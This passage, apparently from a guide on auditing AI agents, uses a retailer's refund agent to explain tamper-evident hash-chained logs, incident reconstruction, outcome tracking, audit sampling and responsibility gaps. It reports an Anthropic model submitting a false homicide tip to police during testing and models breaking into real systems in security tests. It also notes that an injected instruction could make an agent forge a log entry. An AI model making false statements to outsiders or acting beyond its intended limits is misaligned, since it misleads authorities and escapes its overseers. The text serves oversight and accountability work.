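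The biggest burden is the time it takes to read the record. If each refund produced 20 entries and a person spent ten seconds on each entry, reading a month's entries would take about 556 hours. That is more than the 500 hours the retailer would need to review every refund carefully, at three minutes each, before paying it.

A program therefore has to do most of the reading. Each night it can test every refund against every rule and sort the results into "comply", "violate" and "undecidable". If it found 10 violations and 30 undecidable refunds in a month, a clerk could spend three minutes on each and finish in two hours. The clerk should also read a few complete records chosen at random, because the program tests only the rules that someone wrote down. If the retailer uses a language model to summarise long records, each statement in the summary should link to the original entries, because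 the summary may contain mistakes.

The retailer should investigate undecidable refunds as promptly as violations. If undecidable refunds jump from one a day to 300 a day after a software update, a field has probably stopped reaching the record, though the agent may be behaving exactly as before. Each day the fault continues, the retailer permanently loses the ability to check about 300 refunds.

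## Keeping the record trustworthy and reconstructing events from it

A complete record is still weak evidence if someone could have edited it unnoticed. Suppose the retailer keeps its audit trail in an ordinary database table. An engineer who stole $100 could change the kettle refund from $48 to $148 to make the missing money look like part of the refund. The nightly rule check would still return "comply", because $148 is below the $200 limit.

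### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues rank records by how well they resist this kind of editing. Only two of the approaches they surveyed protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident.

| Level | How it works | What an engineer who controls the log could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: editable | Nothing protects the entries | Change anything unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The system accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | Get around the restriction and leave no mathematical trace |
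| 2: hash-chained | Each entry carries a code that depends on all the entries before it | Recalculate every code after the change |
| 3: signed | The system also signs entries or batches with a secret key, and outsiders can check the signatures | Recalculate the codes and sign again, with access to the key |

The code in a hash chain is a hash, a short value that a program calculates from data of any length. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a different one. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different inputs produce the same SHA-256 hash.

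Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the usual formula for a chain, slightly simplified here:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous link, and ‖ means that the program joins the two before hashing them.

SHA-256 is too long to work by hand, but a toy hash shows the principle. The chain starts from 100. Each new link comes from multiplying the previous link by 17, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits.

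| Record | Refund | Calculation | Link | Link if record 2 becomes $148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 100 × 17 + 25 = 1,725 | 725 | 725 |
| 2 | $48 | 725 × 17 + 48 = 12,373 | 373 | 473 |
| 3 | $120 | 373 × 17 + 120 = 6,461 | 461 | 161 |
| 4 | $60 | 461 × 17 + 60 = 7,897 | 897 | 797 |

If the engineer changes only the amount, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 473 where the log has 373. Correcting the second link moves the mismatch to the third, so the engineer has to replace every link from the second onwards. The toy hash would miss a change from $48 to $1,048 because the last three digits stay the same. Changes that SHA-256 would miss are not as easy to find.

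However, replacing all the links is quick. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system, reports that adding one entry to its hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. If each refund produces 20 entries, the retailer writes 2.4 million a year. At the reported speed, the engineer could rebuild the year's chain in less than two seconds, and the new chain would pass every check.

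Signatures prevent this only if the engineer can't use the signing key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with an attacker who takes over the logging machine. In its design, the machine keeps replacing its key and erasing the old one, so an attacker who breaks in at noon can't forge the morning's entries without detection. The design doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, or guard against an owner who kept the original key.

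The retailer can guard against its own staff rewriting the record by sending a signed checkpoint of the latest link to someone outside the company. If its accountants received 897 on the night of the refund, a rebuilt chain ending in 797 would not match. Someone could still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint unnoticed, which is up to about 330 refunds with nightly checkpoints and about 14 with hourly ones.

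### Proving that one record is in the log

A chain is an awkward way to prove a single refund to an outsider. The retailer would have to hand over every later record too, including other customers' data, so that the outsider could recalculate the final link.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the hashes in a tree instead. With four refunds, the program hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. It then hashes the two pair results together to get the root, a single value that the retailer signs and gives to outsiders.

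To prove that refund 2 is in the log, the retailer supplies that refund, the hash of refund 1 and the combined hash of refunds 3 and 4. The outsider hashes refund 2, combines the result with the two supplied hashes in order and compares the final hash with the root. A proof for a log of four records requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records requires 20, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. The retailer's log would reach that size in just over five months. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain might need 800 megabytes.

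Such trees already existed, but Crosby and Wallach added a short proof that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Their design also lets the owner delete old entries and prove that it removed only those an agreed rule allowed. This would help the retailer if it had to erase customers' messages.

These proofs reveal tampering only if an auditor asks for them and checks them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's owner may be dishonest and that at least one outside auditor is honest.

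### Missing entries and false ones

A hash protects whatever went into the log, whether or not it was true. If the warehouse scanner recorded the wrong date, the chain preserves the wrong date. If a program used an old key to pay a refund without going through the gateway, the refund was never in the chain, so there is no broken link to reveal it.

A chain can also lose its newest entries without any sign of damage. If the fourth refund disappears from the example, the three remaining links, 725, 373 and 461, are still correct. Shaw produced this failure in Oathpost, a program that decides whether agents' tool calls may go ahead. Shaw set its database to confirm entries before they reached the disk, then crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions that Oathpost had already delivered vanished from the log, but all five chains still passed verification.

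By default, Oathpost stores each decision on disk before answering and refuses the call if it can't. Shaw tested this with 155,946 requests over 70 runs, which included crashes, frozen programs, network failures and a full disk. The log contained every decision that Oathpost had delivered. Shaw built both the program and the test, ran everything on one laptop and did not test a power cut, so the result shows that the design can work, but not how often it would fail elsewhere.

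In the same runs, the log recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them. Another 4,548 arrived after the two-second deadline, when Oathpost's own client software would have stopped waiting. An "allowed" entry therefore doesn't prove that the agent paid the refund. Every night, the retailer has to compare the gateway's log with the payment system's and check each for entries missing from the other.

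The retailer should also configure the gateway to refuse any refund it can't record. At the retailer's volume, an hour without a working log would delay about 14 refunds, which is better than having to explain a payment with no record. An agent that controls something more urgent might need to keep working during an outage and store a note of each unrecorded decision locally, which Oathpost also supports.

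### Who should hold the log

The people who run the agent shouldn't control its log. The US standards institute NIST warns in *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* (reproduced by CSF Tools) that people with privileged access to a system that audits them may obstruct the audit or change the records. Another NIST control, *AU-9(2) Store On Separate Physical Systems Or Components* (reproduced by myctrl.tools), calls for storing the records on a physically separate system, so that an attacker who takes over the audited system doesn't automatically get the records too. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because both were on the same volume, and an audit trail stored there would have been lost too.

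The agent should have no write access to the logs. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a summary of the guidance, lists a ban on log writes from the isolated environments where agents run. CyberScoop reports that the agencies describe deleted audit trails as one consequence of agent failures.

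An agent can damage a log without trying to hide anything. For example, it might delete old log files because someone asked it to free up disk space. The agent shouldn't even have permission to add entries, because hidden instructions in a customer's message could lead it to write a false one, such as "approved by clerk 22". The gateway should write the log instead, using what it observes directly.

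At the retailer, an internal auditor who reports to the finance director could own the log. The gateway could add entries, the engineers and the head of customer operations could read them, and any deletion would need two people. A separate service should hold the signing key and sign entries for the gateway without revealing the key. A smaller company where one engineer administers everything can still email a checkpoint to its accountants each night at almost no cost.

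If the agent's supplier keeps the only detailed log, the retailer depends on a company that may be at fault. A daily copy with its own checkpoint removes most of that dependence.

### What checking and recording cost

Aegis produces signed, hash-chained records as it checks tool calls. Checking and recording together add a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the added delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers selected.

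The timing result is more convincing than the perfect score against attacks, because a program that missed 6% of such attacks would still block all 48 about one time in 20. Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but that is only six calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. If the retailer's calls resembled those in the test, Aegis would hold up between 40 and 260 legitimate refunds each month.

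The time needed to record a decision depends mainly on where the entry is stored. *Governed MCP* reports 0.73 microseconds for writing an entry to a buffer, which the system copies to permanent storage later, so a crash might erase recent entries. Oathpost took an average of 12.9 milliseconds because it waited for the database to store each entry safely. One organisation's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The retailer writes about one entry every 13 seconds, so the slower method is easily fast enough for it.

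### When the log is missing

An agent's text often gets separated from its log, for instance when an employee pastes it into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can still tell which of several agents wrote each part. The method gives every agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. The shifts are too small for a reader to notice, but an auditor who has the keys can calculate which one best fits each passage and where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

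With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. The researchers then tried the harder task of naming the agent responsible for a failure by having a model search the transcript in three different ways.

| Transcript | Correct agent named, ordinary text | Correct agent named, text with hidden signals |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35% to 54% | 33% to 54% |
| Boundaries between messages scrambled | 25% to 34% | 35% to 37% |
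| All agent identifiers removed | 0% to 4% | 21.5% to 24.5% |

With the identifiers removed, ordinary text recovered almost nothing. The hidden signals did better, but the answer was wrong more than three times in four. Even a complete transcript led to the right agent only about half the time at best, so an investigator shouldn't accept a model's conclusion about which agent was to blame without checking it.

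The method also requires every agent to use its key from the start, and heavy rewriting weakens the signal. It would be of little use for the kettle refund, because a call such as "refund $48.00 on order 20931" has too few words to carry the signal. It cannot recover a missing approval or show that a refund complied with policy.

### Working through an investigation

Suppose an accountant finds that the retailer refunded the kettle twice on the same night. The investigation should start by preserving the evidence, before anyone repairs anything. The retailer suspends automatic deletion, copies the logs from the gateway, the payment company, the agent's supplier and the warehouse, and saves the agent's configuration. It should do this quickly, because a supplier that keeps its logs for 30 days will have deleted that night's logs by day 40. The retailer then calculates a hash of each copy and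 gives the hashes to someone outside the investigation, who can later confirm that the copies haven't changed. If wrong payments are still going out, the retailer has to stop the agent first, even though this may erase what the agent held in memory.

Next, the investigator aligns the clocks. The gateway received confirmation of the first payment at 3:12:07, but the payment company's log dates that payment to 3:10:37, before the gateway had allowed it. The payment company's times are also 90 seconds earlier for all 20 other refunds the investigator checks, so its clock is slow and every time in its log needs 90 seconds added. Without this correction, the first payment would look unauthorised.

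The investigator then joins the records from the different systems by refund number wherever possible. Shaw's test similarly matched requests to log entries by a unique number instead of by time, because delayed answers make times unreliable. The first payment has the number R-4817 in both logs, but the second has no refund number and no matching entry at the gateway.

Joining records is harder when several companies each hold a part and none wants to show the others everything. Nian and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose that every agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on, so an investigator can trace the citations back. The equipment maker, the operator, the insurer and the regulator would all hold the same root hash, and none could rewrite the record alone. Du and Chen tested this on language models solving maths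 problems and on scenarios based on robot accidents, not on commercial payments. Until suppliers adopt something like it, the retailer's best option is a contract that requires them to keep its refund number in their logs and hand over the entries on request.

With the records joined, the investigator can rebuild the sequence:

| Corrected time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3:12:06 | The gateway allows refund R-4817 for $48 | Gateway log, which matches that night's checkpoint |
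| 3:12:07 | The payment company pays $48 | Payment log and bank record |
| Unknown | Someone or something requests another refund with the old key | No record of the request |
| 3:15:40 | The payment company pays another $48 | Payment log and bank record |

The investigator checks each payment against the rules in force that night. The first payment complied, but the second broke two rules because it bypassed the gateway and was a second refund on the same order, which a clerk should have handled.

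The last step is to mark what the evidence can't establish. Du and Chen sort evidence into certified, suspect and missing. In their scheme, deleting a message can widen the range of possible responsibility, but it can't clear anyone or strengthen the case against someone whose own messages all pass the checks. They also acknowledge that no log can reveal an influence outside the recorded channel, such as a phone call asking an engineer to run the refund again. The investigator therefore needs to interview people as well.

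Who should be held responsible for the second payment is a separate question, and the evidence may not answer it. Suppose three programs could read the file containing the old key, and the server deleted its access log after 14 days. The investigator can name the three programs but has to record the one that made the payment as unknown.

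## Finding out what the executed decisions led to

Outcome observability is the ability to learn what an executed action led to, beyond the fact that the system accepted it. Even a complete, unaltered log can't show the retailer that the returned parcel held the wrong kettle. The retailer has to arrange outcome observability separately, because most results appear in places that the agent's software never reads.

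### Four meanings of "success"

A log entry marked "success" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | How the retailer can check | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepted the call | Read the payment company's reply | Yes, at 3:12:07 a.m. |
| The record changed | Look up the order and the bank statement | Yes, $48 left the account |
| The action followed the rule | Compare it with the refund policy | Yes, the parcel came back on day 12 |
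| The result was good | Find out what happened afterwards | No, the parcel held an older kettle of a different make |

Knowing that an action was accepted, or that it broke a rule, isn't enough to know its outcome. A payment company may accept a refund that the bank then rejects because the customer has closed the account. An agent may also break a rule without doing harm, for instance by refunding a loyal customer one day after the refund deadline.

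If the payment company accepts 9,980 of the month's 10,000 refund calls, a monitoring screen could show a success rate of 99.8%. It would show the same rate even if none of the customers who received those refunds was entitled to one.

### Why results are hard to see

Many results come late. If the warehouse takes a week to open each parcel, about 2,300 of the month's refunds have no result yet when the month ends. If 1% of parcels hold the wrong item, the warehouse will have found about 77 of them in the 7,700 it has opened. Counting the unopened parcels as fine would make the rate 77 out of 10,000, or 0.77%. The retailer should leave those parcels out of the calculation until someone opens them.

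Results also appear in other departments' systems. Warehouse staff know about the wrong kettle, the finance team knows about rejected payments, and the complaints team receives the angry emails. If each team includes the refund number, R-4817, in its entries, a program can link them to the original record. The linked entries can establish what happened after that one refund, but only for results that somebody entered.

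People outside the organization may not report how a decision affected them. A customer who is owed $48 may decide that arguing isn't worth an evening, and one who was sent the money by mistake has good reason to keep quiet.

Other results depend on what would have happened otherwise. A customer who gets a refund within a minute may buy again the next month, but might have done so anyway. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on how people evaluate decision software, notes that outcomes are visible only under the decision that someone made. Even visible outcomes may be poor substitutes for the result that matters. Courts, for example, use a new arrest as a stand-in for a new crime. The retailer might similarly treat a closed ticket as a sign of a satisfied customer, although some customers close tickets because they have given up.

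### What a refusal hides

A lender has to grant a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain selective labels, where the decision determines which cases get a "label", meaning a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, which Lakkaraju and colleagues studied in 2017. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

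The retailer has the same problem with refusals. Suppose a customer claims that an item broke after the return period, the agent proposes a refusal, and a clerk decides. The customer sends the item in for a technician to test only if the clerk accepts the claim. The retailer therefore learns about claims it was wrong to accept but almost nothing about claims it was wrong to refuse.

Suppose clerks refuse 150 of these claims in a month. Fifteen customers complain, and the retailer tests their goods. Nine of the 15 items (60%) are faulty, so the retailer reverses those decisions. It still doesn't know whether the other 135 refusals were right, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9 to 144, or 6% to 96% of the total.

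Estimating the missing outcomes from accepted claims that look similar is risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that this is harder when the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the data. If a clerk refused certain claims because the customer sounded unsure on the phone, those claims differ from the accepted ones in a way the record doesn't capture. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail even without such hidden information. Those corrections need some accepted claims of every kind, so they fail if the clerks refuse every claim about a particular toaster. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling part of the gap with cases on which experts consistently agree, but this would not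 help the retailer if all its clerks had misread the same sentence of the policy.

Differences between clerks can reveal some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the observation that a case refused by one person might have been accepted by another. For example, if software divides 200 claims at random between two clerks, one may accept claims that the other would have refused.

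| | Clerk 17 | Clerk 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 100 | 100 |
| Claims accepted | 10 | 40 |
| Accepted items that proved faulty | 9 | 35 |
| Claims refused | 90 | 60 |

Because the claims were divided at random, both clerks should have received about the same number of genuine ones. Clerk 22 accepted 35 genuine claims and clerk 17 only nine, so clerk 17 must have refused about 26 more of them than clerk 22 did. This raises the minimum number of wrong refusals from 9 to roughly 26. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 60 claims clerk 22 refused were genuine, and with so few claims the estimate is rough.

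The simplest remedy is to collect the missing outcomes. The retailer could choose 30 refused claims at random each month and offer to test the goods for free. If only 20 customers agreed, the results might still be skewed, because customers who know their goods work have little reason to send them in.

### An agent that follows last month's policy

Whether a parcel came back in time doesn't depend on whether the agent paid, so an auditor can judge it from the record in either case. However, everyone may be using the wrong rule to decide what counts as in time.

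Suppose refund policy 8 shortens the return period for kitchen appliances from 30 days to 14. The head of customer operations tells the staff, but nobody updates the agent or the gateway, and both keep using policy 7. The agent wrongly refunds appliances returned between day 15 and day 30. These make up 3% of all refunds, or 300 a month (about 10 a day). At an average of $60 each, the error costs $600 a day. If the retailer discovers it after 35 days, it has paid out $21,000 that it didn't owe, less whatever it earns by reselling the appliances.

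Nothing in the log looks wrong. The payment company accepts each call and the money arrives. The nightly rule check marks each refund "comply" because it uses the policy version in the refund's own record. The daily total stays at its usual $20,000 because the agent is paying the same kinds of refund as before, although the new policy should have lowered that total by $600.

| Method | What it can establish | Would it reveal the outdated policy? |
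|---|---|---|
| Linking later entries to each refund | What happened after a particular payment | No, because nothing goes wrong afterwards |
| Auditing a random sample | How common an error is among all refunds | Yes, if the auditor uses policy 8 |
| Comparing similar groups | What difference the agent or a rule made | Yes, if clerks handle similar returns under policy 8 |
| Counting complaints and reversals | Which errors people noticed and wanted corrected | No, because the customers gained |
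| Setting alerts on totals | Whether something changed across many cases | Only if someone worked out the expected fall |

### How many refunds to check

If 3% of refunds contain the error, the chance that a random sample of 99 contains none of them is 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95.

At three minutes each, checking 99 refunds takes about five hours and costs the retailer $200. The error costs $4,200 a week. A weekly audit would probably find it after the first week, and the chance of missing it two weeks in a row is about one in 400. If the retailer audited every two weeks, as Dayos seems to do for its IT tickets, the error would cost $8,400 before anyone looked.

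The 95% figure holds only if the auditor checks the refunds against the current policy. An auditor who takes the policy version from the refund record will compare all 99 refunds with policy 7 and pass every one. The auditor should get the current policy from the person who owns it, not from the agent's configuration.

Rarer errors need much larger samples.

| Share of refunds with the error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at three minutes each |
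|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.5 hours |
| 3% | 99 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |

The last sample is larger than the number of refunds the retailer makes in a week. To find an error that rare, the retailer would need a program that tests every refund, or some idea of which refunds to check. An auditor who picks out suspicious refunds will usually find more errors per hour, but needs a random sample to estimate the error rate across all 10,000.

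An audit that finds no errors in a sample doesn't prove that there are none elsewhere. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the error rate could still be. If *n* random cases contain no errors, the upper limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time. For the retailer, a 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong refunds a month, worth $6,000.

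Small samples also cause false alarms. Under the retailer's standing approval, the agent is suspended if sample checks find errors in more than 4% of refunds, which means at least four errors in a sample of 99. If the agent is normally wrong in 2% of cases, chance alone will produce four or more errors about one week in seven. If the outdated policy raises the error rate to 5%, the audit will still find fewer than four errors about one week in four, too few to suspend the agent.

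The auditor should therefore look at the cause of each error as well as the number of errors. A misread order number may be a one-off, but an agent that refunded one appliance under an expired rule probably refunded every similar one. A program could then find all 350 wrong refunds from the 35 days by searching the full record for appliances returned after day 14.

### Totals, complaints and comparison groups

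An alert on single cases would never be triggered by the outdated policy, because each refund is below $200. An alert on the overall total could also easily fail to detect 10 refunds, because the retailer makes about 333 a day and that number commonly rises or falls by 18 by chance.

The error is easier to see in smaller groups. Suppose appliances normally account for 280 refunds a week, 70 of them for items returned after day 14. Policy 8 should cut the weekly number to 210. If it stays at 280, the gap of 70 is nearly five times the usual chance variation of about 15. Someone has to write down the expected fall when the policy changes, because an alert set only for sudden jumps won't go off when the number stays the same.

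Complaint and reversal rates are better at detecting errors that hurt customers than other errors. They are easy to collect, and a sudden rise justifies investigation. A fall is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the retailer may have made the complaint form harder to find. The retailer should also count decisions that its own staff reverse, such as payments that the finance team cancels before they settle.

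The retailer needs a comparison group to learn what difference the agent itself makes. Suppose it randomly assigns 5,000 requests to the agent and 5,000 to clerks, then counts how many customers buy again within 90 days. If 31% of the agent's customers and 30% of the clerks' customers do, the retailer can't conclude that the agent keeps more customers, because chance alone could easily produce gaps of up to about 1.8 points. IMDA recommends rolling agents out gradually while monitoring them continuously. A gradual rollout provides a temporary comparison group, as long as the retailer doesn't give all the easy cases to the agent.

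### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, one of Anthropic's AI models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days. The company later included the case in its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been set up to invent and perform example tasks automatically on randomly selected web pages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it filled in the tip form on a police website about unsolved murders, leaving the name and contact fields empty. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described a sighting of someone "matching the description". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026),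 citing Anthropic's report, notes that the website contained no description of the killer.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The website accepted and stored the tip, and the model had arguably kept to its written rules, so only a check for success in the fourth sense would have exposed the problem.

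Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. The police say the company told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, but Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police had not known about the tip until then. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

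Anthropic could have learned from its records that the model had submitted the form, but not what the police did with it. The police had the tip but no sign that an AI model had written it. An organisation in Anthropic's position can't rely on outsiders to complain about an AI system's action if they don't know an AI system took it. It could list every form that its agents submit to outside websites and have someone read a sample each week. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has taken the stricter course of switching off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

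Anthropic also discovered a more serious incident late. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during security tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

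Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Anthropic published this result 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic rates it as much less severe than the four incidents, but a search for break-ins can easily miss a false statement on a form.

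An auditor can't detect errors in refunds that are missing from the list being sampled, however large the sample is. The retailer's auditor should therefore draw the weekly sample of 99 refunds from the payment company's list, which includes any refund that bypassed the gateway.

### Judging a decision by its result

Once the retailer tracks results, it may start to assume that every bad result came from a bad decision. Psychologists call this outcome bias. The kettle refund cost the retailer $48, but it was a sound decision given the evidence available at 3:12 a.m.

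Outcome bias can also lead people to excuse a bad decision. Anthropic describes the cases in its October report as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police tip had little impact because it ended up as spam, and ABC News reports that officials did not explain why it did. If the website had forwarded the tip, the model's action would have been the same, but detectives might have spent days on a sighting that never happened.

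The retailer can reduce the bias by having the auditor judge each refund before seeing its outcome. The auditor reads the evidence the agent saw and decides whether the payment was right under the current policy, then opens the later entries from the bank and the warehouse. This takes little extra time if the record keeps those entries separate from the evidence.

Results are still the right test of the policy. If 1% of parcels hold the wrong item, the retailer loses about $6,000 a month. Holding every refund until someone opens the parcel would prevent the loss, but about 9,900 honest customers would then wait an extra week for their money. The head of customer operations might reasonably accept the loss. If the share rose to 5%, the loss would be $30,000 a month, and the policy would need to change even if the agent had applied it correctly every time.

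## Who is responsible when nobody approved the particular action

In the case of the outdated refund policy, the agent made 350 refunds over 35 days and paid out $21,000 that the retailer didn't owe. Nobody approved the refunds individually, but the head of customer operations had approved refunds of that kind in advance. An engineer had loaded the policy while it was still current, and the agent followed it. The retailer can establish all of this from its records and still not know whom to hold responsible.

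Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm has occurred but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. They disagree about whether AI really creates such gaps.

### The argument for a gap

According to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The paper first applies this to ordinary machines. Operators can learn from the manual how a machine will behave, so those who run it as directed accept responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

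A machine that learns while it works no longer behaves as its manual describes. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which badly damages the business. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which seems unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what they do.

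The refund agent fits this argument only partly. Most agents built on language models don't retrain themselves as they work. They are hard to predict because they read new text in every case and a supplier may replace the model. The head of customer operations therefore can't foresee a particular refund but can know how often the agent is wrong. If the error rate is 2%, the head signs the standing approval knowing about 200 refunds a month will be wrong, at a cost of about $12,000.

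Matthias rejects this answer in a footnote. Even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, any particular one may not, so Matthias considers the figure useless for assigning responsibility. This is a good argument against blaming the head for one particular refund, but a much weaker defence of the decision to run the agent at all. A manager who knows the error rate, can compare it with the clerks' and is free to refuse to sign has both knowledge of and control over that decision.

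Managers don't know about every refund an AI agent pays. They didn't know about every refund when clerks paid them either, but the clerk who had seen the case could answer for it. The agent now does the clerk's work but can't take on that responsibility.

### Four kinds of gap

The word "responsibility" covers several different things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only a gap in culpability, and adds three other gaps.

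| Gap | What is missing | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because they intended the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it | The agent pays for a parcel that holds the wrong kettle, although everyone acted reasonably |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to the people it affects | A clerk can't tell a customer why the agent paid a neighbour at once but held the customer's own request |
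| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | This doesn't arise, but it would if a city used the agent to refund parking fines |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job and are able and motivated to do it | Nobody thinks it is their job to update the agent's copy of the policy |

A better audit trail would help the clerk explain the held request, but it wouldn't get anyone to update the policy. The retailer therefore has to identify which gap it has before choosing a remedy.

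Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the culpability gap predates learning machines. Large organisations have long had the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them knew or controlled enough to deserve blame. AI adds more contributors and makes the process harder to understand. In a car with automated driving, for example, a crash may depend on the driver, the manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from other drivers and a licensing agency.

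The outdated policy supports their view. An ordinary program with a fixed 30-day rule would have made the same 350 payments. The error arose because several people shared the work of changing the policy, and none of them was in charge of the agent's part.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also explain why a culpability gap matters even to people who dislike blame. If everyone involved can count on a valid excuse, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people may look for a scapegoat.

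### Blame for the wrong person, or for nobody

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the scapegoat problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open but a control room light showed the operators only that the system had sent a signal to close it.

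The retailer would create a moral crumple zone if it made a clerk approve 450 refunds an hour and then disciplined the clerk for a wrong one. Reviewers miss many errors even at a slower pace, so the clerk would have had little chance of preventing the error and much less control than the manager who set the pace.

In other organisations, nobody is held responsible. Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), describes accountability sinks, arrangements such as rule books or computer systems that cut off a decision from the people it affects. A customer who is told "the system won't let me" has probably encountered one. The clerk who says it can't change the policy, and the head of customer operations, who can, never hears the complaint.

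Davies writes about organisations in general, and a printed rule book can also be an accountability sink. An agent makes one easier to maintain, though, because it can answer every complaint politely at any hour without passing any on. The retailer can check for this by counting the complaints that reach the head. If 120 customers complained about refunds last month and the head saw none of those complaints, the retailer has an accountability sink, however good its audit trail is.

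### The case that there is no new gap

Other philosophers think Matthias's problem is not serious, or not new. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. In *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), Marino and Tamburrini accept that people can't fully predict what a learning robot will do, and ask how society should assign responsibility and liability given that limit.

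People can also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that a person of high enough rank could sign a "blank check" for a military robot, taking responsibility for whatever it did, even without any other causal link to its actions. On this view, an organisation that delegates decisions to an agent can choose at the same time who answers for the results.

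The retailer's standing approval is similar, but it limits the amount. The agent can pay out at most $30,000 a day, so if nobody could notice a fault until a weekly audit, it could pay out at most $210,000 before then. The head of customer operations can decide whether that risk is acceptable. Without the daily limit, the head would be accepting responsibility for an unknown sum.

This approach is weak because people can sign for things they don't control. Suppose the retailer had a junior supervisor sign the approval but didn't allow the supervisor to suspend the agent. The retailer would have a responsible person on record, but the supervisor would be in a moral crumple zone, where they could be blamed for actions they had no power to stop. Accepting responsibility in advance is fair only if the person understands the risk, is free to refuse and can stop the agent.

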